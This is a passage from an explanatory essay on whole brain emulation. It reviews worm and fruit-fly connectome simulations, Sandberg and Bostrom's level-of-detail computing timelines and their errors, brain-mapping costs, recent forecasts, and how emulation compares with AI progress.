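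The experiment has limits. The fit was poor even in the mutants, so signalling by peptides accounts for only part of the mismatch. The model's equations could also be wrong. The worms tested were not the ones that had been mapped, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that up to 40 or 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms. The engineered worms were also much less active than normal ones. Diffusion works well in an animal a millimetre long, but Randi and colleagues suggest that it may be slower or weaker in a larger brain.

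### A spiking model of the fly brain

The fruit fly gives a more encouraging result for simple models. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a spiking model of 127,400 neurons from the connectome of an adult female's brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is the input it is receiving. Without new input, g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each downstream neuron by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two. The change is positive if the first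 neuron's predicted transmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. The researchers tuned only the 0.275 figure and took the other numbers from the connectome or from earlier work on flies.

The researchers tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis (mouthpart), and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

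The largest test used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the flies' movements with the model's predictions for MN9.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no extension" would have scored 87%, because most types do not make the proboscis extend. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of the 14 types that do, with one false alarm. Eleven random picks would have included one or two of the 14 on average.

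The often-quoted figure of 91% is the share of the model's 164 predictions that agreed with experiments. Most of those predictions come from the screen of 106 types. Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy without the screen, which leaves 58 predictions if each type counts as one. The predictions are about such things as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it stops the fly from feeding, and they come from the feeding circuit and a second circuit for cleaning the antennae. The 91% therefore does not measure how much of the fly's behaviour the model reproduces or how accurately it simulates neural activity. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

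Some of the successful predictions were new discoveries. Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the antennal circuit, two groups of touch neurons each have many synapses onto the same cell. The model correctly predicted that only one group would activate it strongly, which nobody could have predicted by counting the direct synapses.

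The fly model got a cell type called Phantom wrong, probably because the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. Another type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the researchers disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. So in at least this case, the fly model probably missed the same kind of signalling as the worm model. The fly model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions and internal states such as hunger.

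### Flies with virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company's announcement, reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, says the underlying brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure comes from the screen of 106 cell types, which covered only one movement.

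Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims. The team joined the 2024 spiking model to existing models of the fly's visual system and of its body, which has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, and a few of its output neurons send commands to the body. For example, two of these neurons control steering and another sets forward speed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body.

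The brain model only sends commands, which separate controllers, trained to imitate walking flies, turn into steps. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and it calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because that input has little influence on what the fly does. The feeding and grooming circuits had already worked in the model without a body, so the video adds little evidence about the level of detail needed. Eon Systems says the work doesn't prove that structure alone can recover the fly's full range of behaviour.

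A newer map removes one of the obstacles by letting a simulation follow signals from the brain much closer to the muscles. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system in September 2026. The HHMI Janelia research campus, Google and partners produced the map, which has about 166,700 neurons and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another 2026 map, which traces the links between the nervous system and the rest of the body, suggests that local circuits help the brain control behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

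Within days, people were posting videos of the male connectome playing the video games Doom and Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault investigated them in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or used training to alter its connections. In those cases the training could explain the skill, and almost any large network might have performed as well.

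The comparison with shuffled wiring sets the 2024 model apart from these demonstrations. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a more serious attempt, in which a network with the fly's wiring makes a simulated body walk and turn. But this kind of network learns what to send along each connection, so good walking doesn't show that its signals resemble a fly's.

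### Whether wiring determines activity

A connectome doesn't specify how strong the synapses are or how excitable the neurons are. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much this matters, using artificial networks for which they knew the correct values. A "teacher" network represents the brain. A "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity.

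Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the wiring often wasn't enough to predict a network's activity, because networks with the same connectome could do the same task with different internal activity. But recordings from a small subset of the neurons could remove the ambiguity, after which the student network matched the teacher network in the unrecorded neurons too. Their theory can also identify which neurons are most useful to record.

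This helps the case for emulation, because nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain. But the student starts with a complete map of the teacher's connections. The worm's connectome omits peptide signals, and even the best-fitting strengths for its mapped connections gave a poor match. A few recordings can settle unknown values in a model of the right kind, but they may not fix one that leaves out a whole channel of communication.

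Researchers can also use what a circuit does to estimate properties they haven't measured. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathway and trained its unknown properties until it could detect motion. The activity of its neurons then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although they had not trained it on any of those recordings. They also found that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as in real brains.

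The method weakens the argument that emulation needs no theory, because the researchers had to know that the circuit detects motion. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that the challenge will be to do this for a whole brain, where nobody knows exactly what most of the circuits do.

Modeling a brain from activity recordings alone, without a wiring map, would not be easy either. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks trained on calcium recordings from 284 worms that could forecast a worm's brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Forecasting 180 time steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. Such a network would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

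### How much the fly results prove

The fly results are evidence that a connectome can be useful without detailed physiology. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and tuned one number, yet their model identified most of the neurons that drive a behaviour. For short, innate responses, level 4 seems to preserve much of the information about which neurons excite or inhibit which others.

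It is much less clear that level 4 is enough for a fly, because a model can match a behaviour while leaving out nearly everything about the brain that produces it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simZFish, a model of a zebrafish larva in which each unit represents the average activity of a population of neurons. This makes it a level 3 model, coarser than any spiking model. It uses sight to hold its position in moving water, as the real larva does, and it also works in a swimming robot. Matching this one behaviour doesn't show that level 3 is sufficient for a fish.

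The feeding and grooming circuits were also favourable test cases, since researchers already knew which neurons carry signals into and out of them. The review *Connectomes* (2026) calls a simulation built from a connectome "a twin of the wiring", which runs under assumed rules and in a single state. A living fly responds differently to the same sugar when it is hungry, and a test of how much detail is needed would have to include such changes. It would also have to compare several levels of detail, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed, whereas Shiu and colleagues built their model at only one.

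The biggest omission is learning. The connections in the 2024 fly model never change, and Eon Systems says that plasticity and learning are largely missing from its fly too. This matters less in a fly than it would in a person. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next and that wiring drives much of their function, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Success with a fly's inborn reflexes is therefore a poor guide to how much detail a human emulation needs. No comparable test exists yet for mice or humans. Zanichelli and colleagues found only proofs of concept, such as cortical circuits with partly inferred connections and human-scale simulations that test whether the hardware can handle that scale.

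Researchers could test learning in small animals, because worms can learn to associate a smell with food and zebrafish larvae can learn to ignore a repeated threat. In the larvae, the long-lasting form of this learning requires making new proteins, which belong to level 7, a much finer level of detail than the current models include. A simple rule for how synapses change might substitute for that chemistry, but none of the whole-brain fly models has been used to test such a rule.

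## Emulation timelines when the level of detail is unknown

Forecasters who don't know which level of detail an emulation needs can still make a separate forecast for each level. Sandberg and Bostrom did this for computing power. For each level, they estimated how many calculations per second emulating a human brain would take, and the year in which $1 million would buy a computer that fast.

### A date for each level

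At level 5, for example, they assume that the brain divides into 10^15 electrical compartments, that updating one takes 1,000 operations, and that the computer updates all of them 10,000 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^22 FLOPS (floating-point operations per second).

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* converts its FLOPS estimates into dates by extrapolating two price trends. The computing power that a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

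| Level | FLOPS needed | Year $1 million buys it, supercomputer trend | Year $1 million buys it, ordinary-computer trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8, states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10, single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

Most guesses at the 2007 workshop fell between levels 4 and 6. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, or seven factors of ten. On the supercomputer trend, each factor of ten takes 3.7 years, which adds about 26 years in total. On the ordinary-computer trend, each takes 6.4 years, which adds about 45.

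Exponential growth turns a ten-million-fold uncertainty about the required computing power into an uncertainty of a few decades about the date. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this when they say that exact numbers aren't necessary, since another order of magnitude adds only about five years. If they are right, not knowing the required level of detail means that emulation might come late, but it doesn't prevent us from putting rough limits on the date. The choice of price trend matters about as much as the choice of level, because the two trends give dates 23 years apart at level 4 and 43 years apart at level 6.

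Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. The supercomputer trend easily supports this, but the trend for ordinary computers gives 2068, or about 2049 for a project with $1 billion to spend.

All these dates are for one emulation running at human speed. The path to superintelligence requires many copies or much faster emulations, and a thousandfold increase in either number or speed would add another 11 or 19 years at the same price. A slower emulation could come earlier, but at a thousandth of human speed it would take nearly three years to do a day's thinking.

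### If prices stop falling

Orders of magnitude translate into years only while computing keeps getting cheaper. If prices stopped falling once $1 million could buy enough computing for level 4, level 6 would cost $10 trillion no matter how long anyone waited.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the trends to break eventually. They cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, who thought heat would become the main problem for massively parallel computers and expected them to end up between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Even the top of that range is a tenth of what a level 5 emulation needs. DeBenedictis also thought a dollar a year could eventually pay for 5 to 8 trillion FLOPS. At that price, a level 5 emulation would cost between $1.25 billion and $2 billion a year to run, and a level 6 emulation a thousand times more.

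The level of detail matters much more if growth slows, because level 5 would then be a large government project and level 6 would be unaffordable. With steady growth, needing level 6 instead of level 5 would delay emulation by 11 or 19 years.

### Checking the 2019 date

The earliest date in the table has already passed, and it seems to rest on a mistake. Sandberg and Bostrom started the supercomputer trend from Roadrunner, which reached about 10^15 FLOPS in 2008 and cost about $100 million. Their own formula for supercomputer prices accounts for that cost and gives 2026 as the year when $1 million buys 10^18 FLOPS. The dates in the table are correct only if Roadrunner cost $1 million. Correcting this moves every date on the supercomputer trend about seven years later, to 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6.

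The computing estimate for level 4 also looks ten times too low. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per synapse at each update, and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOPS. The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) also gives about 10^19 FLOPS for a human-scale simulation.

In 2026, $1 million was still not enough to buy hardware that met the original target of 10^18 FLOPS. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a simple human-scale simulation would need about 20,000 GPUs. If 20,000 GPUs provide 10^19 FLOPS, then 10^18 FLOPS takes 2,000, which $1 million would buy only at $500 each. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so $1 million falls short by a factor of about 50.

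These errors change the timeline less than their size suggests, for the reason Sandberg and Bostrom gave. On the supercomputer trend, computing power grows by a factor of 50 in a little over six years. A serious project would also have far more than $1 million, and several AI companies already own clusters of more than 20,000 GPUs. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. But they had to guess the wiring from brain scans much too coarse to show individual cells, so the result was nowhere near an emulation.

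The Fudan simulation ran up to about 120 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes this mainly to the time the GPUs spent waiting for messages from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between processors now limit large simulations more than raw speed does. A human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, while one of the best current GPUs holds 288 gigabytes. FLOPS are therefore an incomplete measure of when the hardware will be ready, even for level 4.

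### The cost of mapping a brain

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to limit large emulations. The worm is good evidence that computing power is not the main obstacle. It has only 302 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call today's models "severely data-constrained", meaning that researchers lack the measurements to set the models' parameters.

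It is much harder to forecast when those measurements will be available. Computers get cheaper because billions of people buy them for other uses, while brain scanning depends mostly on research grants. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the technologies most specific to emulation, such as reading a synapse's function from an image, are the hardest to forecast because few people work on them and there is little commercial demand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

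The cost of mapping brains has fallen a long way. The 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100. That is a 165-fold drop in about four decades, or tenfold every 18 years. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. At the historical rate, getting from $100 to one cent would take around 70 years.

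That extrapolation is not worth much, because mapping costs fall in jumps. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what it would take to map the mouse brain. Schons gives its figures:

| Part of the work | Estimate for a whole mouse brain |
| --- | --- |
| Imaging | $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion |
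| Time for the whole project | Up to 17 years |

Proofreading means checking the software's tracing of each neuron for places where it has split one cell in two or merged two cells into one. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, cuts this work by a factor of about 80. Researchers can also now swell brain tissue to about 20 times its normal size, so that they can trace the neurons with ordinary light microscopes, and the nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein labels that give each neuron its own colour. Schons thinks these methods together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first map would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

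If he is right, the expected cost fell by well over a factor of ten in three years, which nobody could have predicted from the previous four decades. But nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way. Scaling his estimate up to a human brain gives about $100 billion for the first map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running at their current speed.

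A wiring map also provides only part of the data an emulation needs. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, but Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect recordings ever to cover a whole human brain. Builders will have to infer what the recordings miss from the brain's structure, and there is no trend from which to predict when they will be able to do so.

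The unknown level of detail makes scanning harder to forecast than computing. Each finer level adds a number of years to the computing timeline that forecasters can at least estimate, but it may also require a different kind of measurement when scanning. Cheaper electron microscopes would not supply the chemical data that level 6 needs. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Nobody can estimate how many years that would add, because nobody has a method for applying that many labels across a whole brain.

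### More recent forecasts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the technologies needed for emulation might be available around mid-century, though with wide uncertainty. Later forecasts have stayed close to that date, even though the expected bottleneck has moved from computing to data.

Schons expects accurate emulations of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says the dates could be off by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. That puts the late end of his range for a human close to 2100. His costs could easily be ten times too low. His human budget already assumes that mapping will cost much less than the $100 billion he gets by scaling up from a mouse.

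The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation was "likely a few decades away". It gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. The institute was describing the report that Schons led and one of the institute's researchers helped write, so its estimates are not independent support for his.

None of these later forecasts gives a separate date for each level of detail. Schons bases his on trends and dozens of conversations with experts, and he assumes that work on small animals will show what a larger emulation needs. If that work shows that level 5 or so is enough, the late 2040s are possible, though still optimistic. If learning turns out to depend on chemistry that nobody can measure across a whole brain, even the late end of his range may be too early. He is forecasting a generic emulation built from many people's data,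 and considers copying a particular person a further, more speculative step.

### Whether emulation would arrive suddenly

A forecast of emulation covers both its date and how much warning people would get. The warning depends on whether scanning, translation or simulation is the last capability to mature.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, emulation will arrive gradually. Researchers would already have the scans and working models and be waiting for cheaper computers. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain, so on Sandberg and Bostrom's trends a mouse emulation would come 11 or 19 years before a human emulation at the same price. The first human emulations would be few and slow, and would grow in number and speed as computing prices fell.

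If scanning is the last required technology to mature, people would probably see emulation coming, because someone would have to build and run thousands of microscopes. Its effects could still be abrupt, because the owners of large computers could run many copies of the first usable scan almost as soon as it existed.

Emulation would arrive with the least warning if scanning and computing were ready and only translation was missing. For example, discovering how to read a synapse's strength from an image might make existing scans usable. In a 2014 discussion on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar case, in which neuroscience might remain very poor while imaging and computing became good enough to run an emulation anyway. He thought this could lead to a huge jump in what machines can do. Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, compared emulation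 to stealing a locked-away technology. Thieves can get better at picking locks for years but gain nothing until the lock opens.

The required level of detail affects which of the capabilities needed for emulation arrives last. If level 4 is enough, the largest data centres can already come close to running a human emulation, and computing power will not delay it. If level 6 is necessary, a human emulation needs about a million times more computing power than Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, and that power could easily be the last capability to arrive. Emulation is therefore likely to arrive earlier and more suddenly if a coarse level is enough than if a fine one is necessary.

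Translation currently looks furthest behind, which makes a sudden arrival more likely. But nobody is likely to spend tens of billions of dollars scanning a human brain until a model has worked in small animals. A breakthrough in translation would therefore probably still leave years of scanning to do, and the purpose of that scanning would be widely known.

### The race with AI

Sandberg and Bostrom said AI might overtake emulation, and they expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in AI. In 2014, Christiano made an argument close to Bostrom's prediction that neuromorphic AI would come first. Christiano pointed out that many stages lie between learning a few useful principles from the brain and copying it in detail, and that people could use what they learned to build better AI long before an emulation was cheap enough to replace human workers. He concluded that brain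 research was more likely to speed up AI than to end in emulation. Grace agreed that the stages exist but expected a jump for many of them, because much of the benefit would come from copying the brain well.

Christiano was right that AI would come first, though AI companies made progress mainly by training larger and larger networks and made little use of brain maps. By late 2026, nobody had emulated a worm, but AI systems were doing skilled work in software, mathematics and scientific research.

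Emulation would also have trouble competing on cost. Schons estimates that a mouse emulation with 10,000 parameters per neuron would have about as many parameters as the largest AI models of late 2025, and a human emulation about a thousand times more. A finer level of detail would add more parameters. He became interested in emulation because he hoped that transferring human thought and behaviour into AI would make it share human values, but he is now less sure of this, given how fast AI is developing.

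AI could still bring emulation forward, and programs such as PATHFINDER have already removed much of the work of mapping. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that it will shorten the whole project as much. Emulation requires dozens of steps in sequence, many of them physical, and better software won't speed up a chemical that takes days to soak into tissue. He may be underestimating much more capable AI, which might, for instance, need far fewer experiments to find out which details a model can leave out. But an AI able to bring human emulation forward by decades would probably be close to superintelligence already, so emulation would no longer be the first route to it.
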